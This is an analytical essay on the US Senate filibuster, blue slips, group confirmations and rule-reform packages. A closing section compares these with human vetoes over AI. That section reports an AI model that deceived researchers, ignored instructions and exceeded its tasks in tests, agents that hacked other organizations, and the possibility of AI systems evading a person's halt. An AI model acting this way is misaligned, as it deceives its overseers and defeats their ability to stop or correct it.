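After April 2017 a minority could still use up the Senate's time, because every successful cloture vote on a nominee allowed up to 30 more hours of debate. In April 2019 Republicans used the nuclear option to cut this to two hours for district judges and for all but the 21 highest executive posts. Unlike the 2013 cut, this one had no end date and was imposed by the majority.

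The minority could still refuse unanimous consent and make the Senate vote on each nominee. The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) reports that before November 2013 the Senate confirmed the vast majority of nominees without a roll-call vote. That share fell to 37 percent in 2023 and 2024, when Republicans were in the minority, and to zero in the first nine months of 2025, when Democrats were in the minority.

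John Thune, the Republican majority leader, then created a way to confirm nominees in groups:

1. On September 8 he submitted a resolution that would let the Senate consider 48 nominees together.
2. On September 9 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, argued that the resolution was legislation, so that taking it up would effectively require committee approval and 60 votes. The Senate rejected his argument, 53 to 46.
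3. On September 11 cloture on the resolution failed, 52 to 47. Thune then used the nuclear option, and the Senate decided, 53 to 45, that a simple majority was enough.
4. On September 17 the Senate did the same for cloture on the nominees themselves, and a day later it voted on all 48 at once.

Shortly before the decisive vote on September 11, senators paused to debate a bipartisan resolution that would have set rules for group votes. They couldn't agree, and Thune went ahead with the vote. In October the Senate confirmed 107 nominees in a single vote.

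The majority can now confirm a package of dozens or even hundreds of nominees in about ten days without unanimous consent, although the package can't include federal judges or nominees to the 21 highest posts. Committee customs also weakened. On September 8 and 9, senators raised points of order against 33 nominations. Committees had approved most of these by voice vote, which doesn't prove that a majority was present. The Congressional Research Service expects committees to hold more recorded votes as a result.

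Republicans risked little by allowing group votes on nominees. Since 2013, a Democratic majority with a Democratic president had been able to confirm almost anyone it wanted, one nominee at a time. Group votes would save a future Democratic majority weeks of floor time, but they wouldn't let it confirm anyone it couldn't already confirm individually.

### The blue slip for trial judges

The blue slip should be easier to abolish than any filibuster, because the chairman of the Judiciary Committee can do it alone, as Chuck Grassley did for appeals court nominees in 2017. He has kept it for trial judges. But Political Wire's *Grassley Rushes Through Trump Judicial Nominees* (2026) quotes a HuffPost report that on November 10, a week after Republicans lost the midterm elections, he abandoned several of the committee's other standard practices to get Trump's judges confirmed before January.

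Later that month a withheld blue slip stopped one of those judges, Elliot Gaiser, a senior Justice Department official whom Trump had nominated to a trial court in Dallas. The slip belonged to Senator John Cornyn of Texas. Ted Cruz, the state's other Republican senator, warned that Democrats would keep the seat "vacant in perpetuity" (Parry, *Fury as Republican Senator Blocks Trump’s Conservative Judge Nomination*, 2026). But the White House withdrew Gaiser on November 30 (Associated Press, *Trump withdraws judge nomination after outgoing Texas Sen. John Cornyn objected*, 2026). Trump then nominated Cornyn's choice, the Fort Worth lawyer Steve Fahey, which left the Senate less than three weeks to confirm him (Birenbaum, *Trump withdraws North Texas judicial nominee Cornyn blocked*, 2026).

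Home-state senators have no such veto over appeals court nominees, but they can sometimes get help from colleagues. Neither of Arkansas's Republican senators had endorsed Lee Rudofsky, Trump's nominee to the appeals court that covers their state. McHardy (2026), in *Trump’s Judge Plot Hits Major Obstacle*, reports that the White House withdrew him after Cornyn and Thom Tillis, who sit on the Judiciary Committee, privately indicated that they would oppose him in committee. Tillis said he was "calling a foul on a process" and wasn't judging the nominee. Cornyn and Tillis are both leaving the Senate in January, so they had little to lose by defying Trump.

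These cases suggest why the blue slip has lasted for trial judges. The 60-vote threshold for nominees mainly helped the minority, so a majority gave up little of its own power by ending it. But every senator can use a blue slip, including those in the president's party, so a chairman who abolishes it takes power from his own colleagues. A trial judge sits in one state, where the senators may have their own candidates. An appeals court covers several states and binds the trial courts below it, so a president gains more from filling its seats freely.

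As of early December 2026, the blue-slip custom is intact for district courts, though it has limited Trump mostly in particular states. The Senate had confirmed 61 judges in this Congress by November 25 (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026). Law360's *Blue-Slip Backed Trump Judge Selections Advance* reports that the first two of his second-term nominees with slips from Democratic senators have reached the floor. The slip will matter less in 2027, when a Democratic chairman can leave any nominee in committee. The custom would next face a hard test if a Democratic president wanted to fill seats in states with Republican senators.

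### Attempts on the legislative filibuster, 2022 to 2026

In April 2017, the month Republicans ended the filibuster for Supreme Court nominees, 61 senators from both parties signed a letter asking Mitch McConnell to preserve it for legislation. Less than five years later, most of the Democrats who had signed voted to weaken it.

In 2021, Democrats held 50 seats plus the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Schumer said that March that ending the filibuster would be "on the table" if Republicans blocked bills on issues such as background checks for gun buyers (Mesa, *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*). In January 2022 he forced a vote on an exception for voting rights legislation. The exception would have required opponents to hold the floor and keep talking, and a simple majority could have passed the bill once they stopped. Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema sided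 with the Republicans, and the exception failed with 48 votes in favor.

That number may overstate the support. Manchin and Sinema had made their opposition clear for months, so a Democrat with private doubts could please the party's voters by voting yes and still expect the exception to fail.

In October 2025, during a shutdown that Democrats had forced, Trump demanded that Senate Republicans end the filibuster. Thune refused, and Republicans kept it. In November, eight members of the Democratic caucus gave them the votes they needed for cloture.

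In 2026 Trump made the same demand for the Save America Act, his voting bill, which the House had already passed. When the White House said in July that Trump's patience was running out, Thune replied that Trump's press secretary "or somebody else" should phone senators and "get the votes" (Alic and Lim, 2026, *Thune retorts after White House says Trump patience is dwindling*). A few days later Trump insisted that Thune already had the votes (Elliott, 2026, *John Thune Isn’t Bowing to Trump’s Pressure*). Thune disputed this when he spoke to reporters.

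The Senate never voted on the change, so the number of Republican opponents is uncertain. John Curtis of Utah wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that he would not support ending or altering the filibuster under any circumstances. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska also refused, and joked about having her answer printed on a T-shirt. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota complained that "25 or 30" other Republicans agreed with him but wouldn't say so, which left the impression that only four or five were opposed. Cramer opposes the change and may have exaggerated, but *Roll Call* also reports that some Republicans were reluctant to defy Trump in public.

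The table compares these attempts with the group votes of 2025 and with the position Democrats will be in next year.

| Proposed change | Majority's seats | Defectors needed to stop it | Opponents in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for voting rights, January 2022 | 50 | 1 | 2 |
| Group votes on nominees, September 2025 | 53 | 4 | None |
| Abolition to pass the Save America Act, 2026 | 53 | 4 | A handful in public, about 30 by Cramer's estimate |
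| Outright abolition, 2027 | 56 | 6 | At least 4 in public |

### After the 2026 elections

Democrats won nine Republican seats in November 2026 and will have their largest Senate majority since 2009, according to Greene. They will still be four votes short of cloture on most bills.

On December 1, Senate Democrats chose Schumer over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland as their leader, by 38 votes to 12. Van Hollen had called the filibuster "anti-democratic", while Schumer hasn't taken a public position since the elections. Asked about it after his victory, Schumer said the caucus would discuss it "at great length", starting very soon (Stella, 2026, *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*).

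The vote wasn't a referendum on the filibuster. Van Hollen planned to look for four Republican votes first and then discuss how much obstruction would justify a change, and he left the timing to the caucus. Mesa points out that Jeff Merkley, who backed Van Hollen, has also joined retiring Republican Steve Daines in proposing a package of rule changes that would keep the 60-vote threshold.

The next day Brett T. (2026) reported in *John Thune Pleads With Democrats Not to Nuke the Filibuster* that Thune was urging Democrats to leave the filibuster in place. Independent Voter News counts four public opponents of outright abolition in the Democratic caucus: John Fetterman, Jacky Rosen, Mark Warner and Angus King. They may be less opposed to smaller changes. Rosen, Warner and King all voted for the voting rights exception in January 2022, as did everyone else in their caucus except Manchin and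 Sinema.

An exception might not stay small, since the limit Democrats set on their own rule change in 2013 lasted less than four years.

### Belief in the norm

Senators who keep the filibuster because they believe in it should defend it whether they are in the majority or the minority. Many have failed that test. Except for Manchin, every Democrat who signed the 2017 letter and was still in the Senate in January 2022 voted for the exception. Mike Lee, a Republican who also signed, led the effort in 2026 to abolish the filibuster for Trump's bill.

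Fetterman moved in the other direction. He campaigned in 2022 to eliminate the filibuster, but in July 2026, with his party in the minority, he called that position "horribly wrong" and described the filibuster as a defense against Trump. In January he will be in the majority, and his vote will show whether he still supports the filibuster when it constrains his own party.

Some senators have defended the filibuster against their own party when it was in power, including Manchin and Sinema and, in 2026, Curtis, Murkowski and Cramer. Thune signed the 2017 letter supporting it. As majority leader, he has refused Trump's demands to end it, and he is now asking Democrats for the same restraint.

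But the Republicans who defended the filibuster on legislation also voted for group confirmations. This needn't be hypocrisy. The 2017 letter defended extended debate "when bills are on the Senate floor" and didn't mention nominees. Susan Collins helped lead the letter effort in the same month that she voted to end the filibuster for Supreme Court nominees. She and others may have always believed that the norm covered only bills, but it's hard to tell whether they did or whether they narrowed it to fit what they had already done.

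### Fear of the next majority

Curtis's written defense of the filibuster is mostly about retaliation. He warned that the agenda of any party that ended it would face "guaranteed death come the next majority". Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, called a rule change "very much a double-edged sword". Van Hollen complains that 41 senators can block bills on voting rights, campaign money and the minimum wage, which are bills Republicans would have to fear if the filibuster ended.

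For this to explain the difference between bills and nominees, a majority must have more to lose, or less to gain, by ending the filibuster on bills. Several things point that way:

- **Reach.** A nominee fills one post, while a law can change the tax system or the rules of elections for the whole country.
- **Compromise.** Sponsors can soften a bill until it has 60 votes, so a filibuster may cost the majority only part of what it wanted. Nobody can amend a nominee.
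- **Other routes.** A majority can already pass many tax and spending measures through the budget procedure, so abolition would add less than it seems to.
- **Permanence.** Federal judges usually serve for life, but the next majority could repeal a law as easily as this one passed it.

Fear of losing the majority doesn't fully explain how Senate Democrats voted in January 2022. Forty-eight of them supported an exception to the filibuster for voting rights legislation, even though they had no seats to spare and an election was ten months away. Some may have counted on the proposal failing.

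In the weeks until January 3, 2027, Republicans still control the House, the Senate and the presidency. If they abolished the filibuster now, they could pass the Save America Act by simple majority, and Trump's veto would then protect them from most Democratic laws for two years. Just The News' *Democrats may have accidentally triggered Republicans to abolish filibuster* argues that Democrats' refusal to rule out abolition may give Republicans a reason to act first. Under the deterrence model, Republicans also have a reason to act first if they are sure enough that Democrats will abolish the filibuster later.

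As of December 5, Senate Republicans have not abolished the legislative filibuster. Either enough of them think Democrats might still refrain from abolishing it in 2029, as Thune's appeal to Democrats suggests, or something besides fear is stopping them.

### A few pivotal senators

The Democrats' attempt to create an exception to the filibuster in 2022 seems to have failed because of two senators, Manchin and Sinema, who have both since left the Senate. The Democrats could not lose a single vote. Had they won two more seats in 2020, they might have passed the exception.

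That account fits Republicans less well. If Cramer's estimate is even half right, about 15 Republicans opposed abolition in 2026, when four were enough to save the filibuster. The senators who spoke out weren't strictly pivotal, because if they had given in, others would have had to take their place. They took most of the blame from Trump and let the others stay quiet. Democrats may have had silent opponents in 2022 too, but the vote that year wouldn't have revealed them, because everyone expected it to fail.

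Counting the holdouts also doesn't explain why they refuse. No Republican refused to support the change in September 2025, so the number of holdouts depends on what a change would do. The count is most useful for prediction. Two more Democrats opposed to ending the filibuster would save it in 2027, and several of the party's new senators, including Adam Hamilton of Kansas and James Talarico of Texas, are moderates from Republican-leaning states.

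### Cover for the majority

Members of the majority party sometimes want its bills to fail. A senator can sponsor a bill that activists demand, vote for it, and rely on the other party to block it. Without the filibuster, that senator would have to help pass the bill or publicly help defeat it.

Senators may treat nominees differently from legislation because nominations are easier to stop quietly. A senator who dislikes a nominee can often block the nomination through a blue slip or a word to colleagues on the committee, as Cornyn and Tillis did in November. It is harder to quietly stop a bill that the president is publicly demanding.

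Direct evidence is scarce because senators who use the filibuster this way have good reason to hide it. The silence of Cramer's colleagues fits the explanation, but they may be quiet only because they fear Trump. The filibuster also provided poor cover in 2026, when Trump blamed Thune and his fellow Republicans for the bill's failure because they could have changed the rule. Once a president makes the filibuster itself the issue, keeping it becomes a visible choice. Even so, a senator who expects to be blamed either way may prefer defending a Senate tradition to attacking a popular bill.

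### The president's veto

From January 2027 Democrats will control both houses of Congress, but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate if all senators vote, 11 more than Democrats have. Abolishing the filibuster would therefore let them pass many bills that would not become law.

The majority's own party held the White House in 2022 and in 2025 and 2026, so the president's veto can't explain why the filibuster survived in those years. The veto is a reason for Democrats to wait, though, and Mesa thinks a showdown is unlikely before the 2028 election.

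Tomasky (2026), in *Why Now—Not 2028—Is the Right Time for Dems to Reform the Filibuster*, argues that having a Democratic Senate and a Republican president makes this the right time to change the rule. The argument has some merit. If Republican senators filibuster a minimum wage bill, Trump never has to take a position on it. Without the filibuster, he would have to sign or veto it before an election. Democrats would also have more leverage over spending bills, which a president can't reject indefinitely without shutting down the government.

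The risk for Democrats in removing the filibuster is that Republicans could win the presidency and both houses in 2028 and become the first party able to pass laws freely without it.

### What to expect in 2027 and 2029

The five explanations predict different behavior, especially if Democrats keep Congress and win the presidency in 2028.

| Explanation | 2027 | 2029, under a Democratic president and Congress |
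|---|---|---|
| **Belief in the norm** | The four public opponents vote against abolition, though their own party is in power | They still refuse, whatever bill is waiting |
| **Fear of the next majority** | Democrats hold back, since Republicans might be the first to benefit | The filibuster is in most danger if Democrats expect to stay in power |
| **A few pivotal senators** | Abolition fails if two more Democrats oppose it, but an exception might pass | The outcome depends on who won and lost in 2028 |
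| **Cover for the majority** | Many Democrats call for abolition, because Trump will veto the bills anyway | Some of them lose interest once the bills could become law |
| **The president's veto** | Democrats make no serious attempt | They try early, because abolition now pays |

If the Senate leaves the filibuster alone in 2027, that would do little to show which explanation is right, because four of them allow for it. The last two rows differ most clearly. If the president's veto is what holds Democrats back, they should become more willing to end the filibuster once that veto is gone. If they value the filibuster as cover, Trump's veto will also give them cover for two years, and they should become less willing to end the filibuster after that.

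Abolition in 2027 looks unlikely, because four senators publicly oppose it and the reward is small. An exception for one kind of bill is more plausible, since three of those four have voted for such an exception before. The outcome in 2029 is much harder to predict. Fetterman's term ends that January, while Rosen, Warner and King have seats that run past it.

Republicans would face the same decision if they won the presidency and Congress instead. Curtis and Cramer will still be in the Senate in 2029, but Murkowski would have to win another term.

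## Ways to restore restraint or replace it

Thune can only ask Democrats to leave the filibuster alone, because nothing obliges them to. Senators and scholars have suggested several ways to make such restraint more likely or less necessary. Others doubt that the old restraint should be restored.

### Does restraint deserve restoring?

One reason for doubt about restoring restraint is that the parties' earlier toleration of each other rested on racial exclusion, as Levitsky and Ziblatt acknowledge. In a talk, Levitsky dated that arrangement from about 1877 to at least the early 1960s, according to a listener's comment on Robin's *Democracy Is Norm Erosion* (2018).

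In the Senate of those years, southern senators showed little restraint in using the filibuster against civil rights bills. They could keep blocking these bills because most senators showed the other kind of restraint and were unwilling to loosen the cloture rule. Someone can therefore want minorities to filibuster less without wanting majorities to leave the filibuster alone.

The political theorist Corey Robin objects to treating norm-breaking as a danger in itself. Levitsky and Ziblatt wrote that polarization over slavery undermined America's democratic norms in the 1850s. Robin replies that a country where some people enslaved others had no real democratic norms to undermine. The abolitionists and the early Republican Party polarized the country because they meant to destroy slavery, and slaveholders were right to see them as a threat to their way of life. If both sides had shown forbearance,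 slavery would have survived. The conflict led to a terrible war, but eventually to more democracy.

Robin concludes that people should judge each norm by what it does for democracy. He suggests that the government shutdown Democrats forced in January 2018 might have served democracy even though it eroded a norm, if it had won protection for immigrants who arrived as children. He admits that only some norms deserve breaking and that it is hard to tell which.

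In a Twitter reply quoted by another commenter, Ziblatt agreed that the United States was not a democracy before 1965 and called the phrase "democratic norms" misleading shorthand, but he denied preferring stability to democracy. Other commenters pointed out that even a protest assembly needs rules about who speaks and for how long, and that people who break one norm can't choose which others will break. One accepted that norm-breaking was justified in the 1850s but thought comparing the present to that decade was a serious misjudgment.

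Pozen (2019), in *Hardball and/as Anti-Hardball*, takes a position between these. He doesn't think a norm deserves protection just because it is a norm. He expects the best amount of hardball to be low but above zero, and he thinks the United States has gone well past it.

Robin's argument shows that forbearance is not always good, but a particular restraint may still be worth keeping. His test is also hard to use in the Senate, because each party would apply it to its own conduct. A majority that sincerely believes its voting bill will save democracy will conclude that the filibuster must be abolished, and both parties have recently had such a bill.

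### Proportionate retaliation

In international law, a countermeasure is an act that would be illegal if it weren't a response to another country's illegal act. For example, if one country illegally closes its airports to another country's airlines, international law may let the second country do the same in return, even if a treaty would normally forbid it.

In his study of how the branches of government retaliate, Pozen argues that unwritten norms regulate retaliation in Washington as well as cooperation, and he compares them with the international law of countermeasures. Under that law, an injured state may retaliate only against a real breach, and only after asking the offender to stop. Its response must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, easy to undo, and it must end when the offender complies.

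Pozen applies the idea to President Obama's June 2012 policy, which shielded about a million immigrants who had come to the country as children. The House had passed a bill to help them, but a filibuster stopped it in the Senate, where 55 senators had voted for it. Pozen offers a sympathetic reading in which Obama was responding to a Congress that had broken the conventions that let government function. He considers this reading plausible but not a full defense, and he warns that some acts of this kind are illegal whatever provoked them.

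The policy meets the reversibility condition above fairly well, because a later president could try to withdraw it. It does less well on the condition that there be a breach, because filibusters of major bills were routine by then and Republicans could say they had broken no convention.

Harry Reid's rule change of November 2013 was more clearly disproportionate. He had a specific complaint, that Republicans had blocked three nominees to the D.C. Circuit, and he had warned them before. But his change covered every nomination below the Supreme Court and had no end date. A proportionate response might have lowered the threshold for ending debate on those three nominees and then restored it. Republicans would have had to trust Democrats to vote for the restoration, since a Senate precedent doesn't expire.

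Retaliation can restore restraint only if both sides roughly agree on what counted as a breach and how serious it was. Pozen acknowledges that countermeasures are prone to error, abuse and cycles of vengeance. Countries can sometimes take a dispute over retaliation to a court or an arbitrator, but senators have no one to rule on whether they overreacted.

In *Strategy When They're Playing Constitutional Hardball*, Tushnet advises a party that is caught up in hardball but wants it to stop. He was writing for Democrats during Trump's first term, and his advice depends on how much power they have.

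When Democrats have little power, they can behave as they think the norms require, by discussing Republican priorities and not using every available means of delay. They can also use foot-dragging and other tactics that the anthropologist James Scott called "weapons of the weak". Tushnet recognizes that these approaches conflict, but he still values activists who demand more resistance, because they remind party leaders to show their objection to the current rules of the game.

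If Democrats had a Senate majority, Tushnet would personally choose tit-for-tat, stalling appeals court nominees and holding any Supreme Court vacancy open until the next election. But he reports that political insiders had almost no interest in this. They seemed more likely to insist that Trump nominate someone like Merrick Garland, a fairly old and well-regarded judge who wasn't an ideological favorite. Tushnet defers to them because he thinks they understand the politics better than he does.

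The insiders' plan resembles Axelrod's advice to retaliate with slightly less force than the other side used. It would respond to the refusal to consider Garland without repeating it. From January 2027, Democrats will have a Senate majority under a Republican president, so they can try the plan if a seat on the Court becomes vacant. Republicans might not recognize it as restraint, because a president who has to give up his preferred nominee may see only obstruction.

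### Anti-hardball

Pozen's other remedy, which he calls anti-hardball, is to change the rules so that both sides have less opportunity and less reason to play hardball. His main example is having a politically neutral body draw electoral districts instead of legislators, as most other democracies do. Legislatures could then no longer redraw maps in the middle of a decade.

He suggests finding such rules by asking what both sides would prefer if they had to choose without knowing which of them would be in power. He suspects most politically engaged people would choose a nonpartisan or bipartisan commission if they didn't know who controlled the legislature.

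He would also give Supreme Court justices 18-year terms, with a new appointment every two years. Each president would then get two appointments per term, and justices could no longer time their retirements to help a party. But a hostile Senate could still refuse to vote on a nominee, so preventing a repeat of the Garland fight would require another rule.

All this assumes that someone can impose the new rule on the politicians who benefit from the old one. Voters sometimes can. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that they may use ballot initiatives to create independent commissions to draw congressional districts. Pozen notes that the ruling is most useful in the 18 states where voters can amend the state constitution without going through the legislature.

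Even where voters create a commission, it restrains only the party that governs that state. When commissions bind one party's states but not the other's, they can look like unilateral disarmament, and voters may abandon them as soon as the other party redraws maps to its advantage. California's voters set aside their commission's map in response to the Texas redistricting of 2025.

In Congress, the party in power usually has to consent to reform. Pozen expected that Republicans would see little reason to reform Supreme Court appointments while they held the presidency and the Senate. He therefore thinks hardball, or at least a credible threat of it, may be the only way to achieve anti-hardball. If Democrats seemed ready to add seats to the Court, Republicans might accept 18-year terms for justices to prevent that.

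Pozen sees a difficulty with threatening something extreme to get a moderate bargain. A party that admits this is its aim loses some leverage, because its opponents may wait for it to back down. But if it hides that aim, it looks like any other party playing hardball, and its opponents may retaliate before anyone proposes a bargain.

Pozen thinks that automatic voter registration and limits on purging the voter rolls would leave less room for partisan maneuvering. But these changes would also help Democrats for a while, so Republicans would fight them. Democrats might have to abolish the legislative filibuster to pass them, and Republicans would be unlikely to see that as an attempt to reduce hardball.

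### Negotiated packages

In a negotiated package, each party gives up a procedural weapon in exchange for something it wants more. The Gang of Fourteen made a similar trade through promises, but a package writes the trade into the rules.

*A Senate Rules Reform Package*, from the Washington think tank FAI, describes grievances that such a trade could settle. The minority can filibuster the motion to take up a bill, and the majority leader then cites the lost time as a reason to move quickly to end debate on the bill itself and to block amendments. The package would set a two-hour limit on debate over most motions to take up a bill. This would remove one of the minority's two chances to filibuster, along with the leader's excuse for rushing debate and blocking amendments.

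On October 8, 2026, Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, and Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, proposed a broader package called "Save the Senate". The table compares current practice with the package's terms, as listed by Krakoff (2026) for Merkley's office in *Daines, Merkley Announce Sweeping Bipartisan Proposal to "Save the Senate"*.

| Action | Current practice | Daines and Merkley's proposal |
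|---|---|---|
| Take up a bill | 60 votes to end a filibuster | No cloture vote |
| Amend a bill | 60 votes to end a filibuster | No cloture vote |
| End debate before final passage of an ordinary bill | 60 votes | 60 votes |
| Pass a bipartisan bill that has cleared committee | Same as any other bill | Quick passage with two-thirds, or a fast track that allows amendments and needs a simple majority |
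| Pass a bipartisan spending bill | Same as any other bill | A fast track that takes two days |
| Confirm a nominee | Cloture vote by simple majority, then more debate | No cloture vote |

A two-thirds threshold is higher than 60 votes, but it would allow faster action. The simple-majority track would change more. Roll Call's *'Save the Senate'?* (2026) describes it as reserved for "robustly bipartisan" bills, so a minority's power to block a bill would depend on how many of its own members must support the bill for it to qualify. A party leader might try to keep those members from signing on.

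Legislative Procedure, a website about how Congress works, objects that the package would limit debate and restrict individual senators' ability to offer amendments, which would shift power from the whole Senate to some of its members.

Under the Senate's existing rules, adopting the package would take 67 votes if every senator votes, so a united Democratic caucus in the new Senate would need 11 Republicans. Senators could instead put some of the terms into a standing order, which operates alongside the standing rules. Ending debate on a standing order takes 60 votes, so the caucus would need only four Republicans.

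Merkley has been seeking support among Democrats, but many were annoyed with him for blocking a vote on changes to a bipartisan permitting bill, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Merkley Irks Colleagues Amid Push to Change Rules* (2026). Tim Kaine and Chris Van Hollen endorsed the package in November, according to Talking Points Memo's *Van Hollen Wants Reform on Senate Rules* (2026). Among Republicans, Daines was still promoting it in early December, according to Ambarian's *As Senate tenure ends, Daines advocates reforms to chamber's rules* (2026), but he leaves the Senate in January. The package remains a proposal, and Roll Call judged in October that it was unlikely to be adopted soon.

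A deal to restore restraint needs to give both sides something, as the Senate's 1975 compromise on cloture did. That year a majority used what later became known as the nuclear option to make it easier to change the cloture rule. Legislative Procedure's *Limiting Debate on the Motion to Proceed* recounts that opponents forced the Senate to reverse that precedent after fifty days of continuous debate. The same year the Senate settled on the three-fifths threshold. The majority got a lower threshold and the minority got the precedent withdrawn, one of the few times the Senate has undone such a step.

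In January 2013 a bipartisan group of eight senators offered a package as an alternative to the nuclear option. One member told the Senate that the threat to use that option troubled him because Senate rules require a two-thirds vote to amend them (Congressional Record). Under the terms listed in Roll Call's *Senate Filibuster Rules Changes at a Glance* (2013), the vote on a cloture motion would come a day sooner if both leaders and seven senators from each party signed it. Sending a bill to negotiations with the House would take one motion instead of three.

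Brookings' *Reforming the Senate at a Snail's Pace* observed that the reform package served leaders' interests more than those of ordinary senators, and doubted that the majority would accept the consequences of using the nuclear option. The package left the minority able to block nominees. The next fight was over nominees, and the majority used the nuclear option ten months after the paper appeared.

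The parties are most likely to agree on a package when the majority wants change but isn't sure it has the votes to act alone. Once the majority is certain of 51 votes, it has much less need for the minority's agreement. In September 2025 Republicans introduced group votes on nominees without Democratic help. Senator Jeff Merkley's office complained that Republicans hadn't consulted Democrats to reach a bipartisan solution, though senators had debated one before the decisive vote.

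### Changes that begin after an election

Pozen's test is to consider what rules people would choose if they didn't know who would be in power. Senators could create some of that uncertainty by agreeing to delay a rule change until after a future election. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment already delays changes in congressional pay until after the next House election.

The deterrence model shows how a delay could help. Suppose a party gains 1 in each period when it governs without the filibuster and loses 1.1 in each period when its rival does. Each party has an even chance of winning each later election, and future payoffs are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per period.

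1. If today's majority abolishes the filibuster immediately, it gains 1 now and can expect 9 × (0.5 − 0.55), or −0.45, from all later periods. The total is 0.55, so it abolishes the filibuster.
2. If abolition begins after the next election, the majority loses the immediate gain and keeps only the −0.45. It leaves the filibuster alone.

Delaying when a reform takes effect removes the advantage of being in power today, but a reform that would benefit both parties over time would still be worth adopting. For instance, if the loss were 0.9 instead of 1.1, the delayed reform would be worth 0.45 to each party.

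Delayed abolition works only if the election is close to a coin toss. If the majority has a 70 percent chance of winning each later election, delayed abolition is worth 3.33 to it in the first example, and the majority will go ahead over its rival's objections. Senate elections are also partly predictable, because only about a third of the seats are up for election every two years. A party with 56 seats can lose five and still have a majority. A delay of six years would be fairer, since every seat would face an election first, but few senators would spend much effort on a reform that far away.

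Daines and Merkley used a weak version of this idea when they published their plan before the midterms and said it was needed whoever won. The Senate would have had to adopt it before November 3 to benefit from the uncertainty. By the time Merkley was seeking votes, everyone knew which party would have the majority.

Another weakness of a delayed rule is that a majority that loses the election can repeal it before the new Senate meets in January. If Republicans had voted in the summer of 2026 to end the filibuster from January 2027 and then lost the election, they would have had two months to reverse their decision by simple majority.

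### Rules that a Senate majority cannot override

A simple majority can override any written remedy that exists only in the Senate's own rules. Legislative Procedure's *Fixing the Senate by Fixing Its Rules* urges senators to change their rules instead of ignoring them, noting that majorities of both parties have set precedents or adopted orders that contradict the written text. But if senators followed this advice and collected 67 votes for a new rule, a later majority could override it with 51. Daines and Merkley's package would keep the 60-vote threshold for final passage, but a majority could still use the nuclear option against it.

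Writing a bargain down still has some value because it settles what the parties agreed to, which the phrase "extraordinary circumstances" did not, and makes a breach easier to see. However, the Senate did not reverse Reid's rule change even though the breach was visible.

The Constitution protects supermajority requirements much more strongly. It requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a president's veto. Many Senate majorities have found that inconvenient, but none has voted to treat a simple majority as enough. The president and the courts wouldn't treat the resulting bill as law, so the majority would gain nothing.

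In January 2025 Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed a constitutional amendment to give the filibuster similar protection. According to Congress.wiki (2025), the amendment would let the Senate end debate on a bill only under the rules in force on January 3, 2025, by unanimous agreement, or with three-fifths of all senators. Two-thirds of each chamber and three-fourths of the states would have to approve it. Representative Jared Golden, a Maine Democrat, was the only other member backing it at the time (*Rep. Jared Golden backs 2 constitutional amendments*, 2025).

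Even a constitutional rule needs someone willing to enforce it. In 1993 the Supreme Court refused to review how the Senate had conducted an impeachment trial, because the Constitution gives the Senate the sole power to try impeachments. Judges might be just as reluctant to decide whether a Senate debate had ended properly, although a rule that specified the exact number of votes required would give them a clearer standard. Courts can protect redistricting commissions more easily, because they can strike down a map and order the state to use another.

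Entrenchment also protects bad rules. If a similar amendment had fixed the cloture threshold at two-thirds in the 1950s, when southern senators were using it against civil rights bills, the Senate could not have lowered it in 1975 without another amendment.

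## Human vetoes over AI that rest on restraint

Senators can use a filibuster to block a bill but not to rewrite it. People hold similar powers over artificial intelligence (AI). A company can decline to release a finished model, and a person supervising an AI system can halt it mid-task. Here, a human veto over AI means a power to stop a model's release or an AI system's action without directing what happens instead.

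Many of these vetoes share the filibuster's weakness, because someone can lawfully remove them and has so far chosen not to. The AI companies' documents don't make this comparison; it is an inference from the Senate's history, and it fits poorly in places.

### What keeps each veto in place

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar' for Safety*). In internal tests, the model reportedly disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission*).

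This veto rested only on OpenAI's own choice, and its leaders could have decided otherwise. The company gave up what Gangwar describes as an expected major improvement on a model it had launched that same month. The decision covered only that model.

OpenAI had already slowed down in August, after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organizations. According to TechSpot, the announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI gave no date for resuming its largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

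Some AI companies write down in advance when they will stop developing or deploying a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI has a counterpart called the Preparedness Framework. Each company still decides whether to stop, but outsiders can compare its decision with what it promised.

Six companies have also made a pledge to the US government, signing a voluntary AI safety accord with President Trump at the White House on September 29, 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord covers internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits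 Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord At The White House?* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. The subtitle of Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The reported terms mostly concern inspection, and because the accord is voluntary, a company still decides whether to release a model that an auditor finds unsafe.

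Whether a person can halt an AI system during a task depends partly on the system, since a capable enough one might find a way around them. Anthropic tries to train its models not to do this. In *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, it asks Claude to generally put safety first when its aims conflict, meaning that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic asks for this because today's models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

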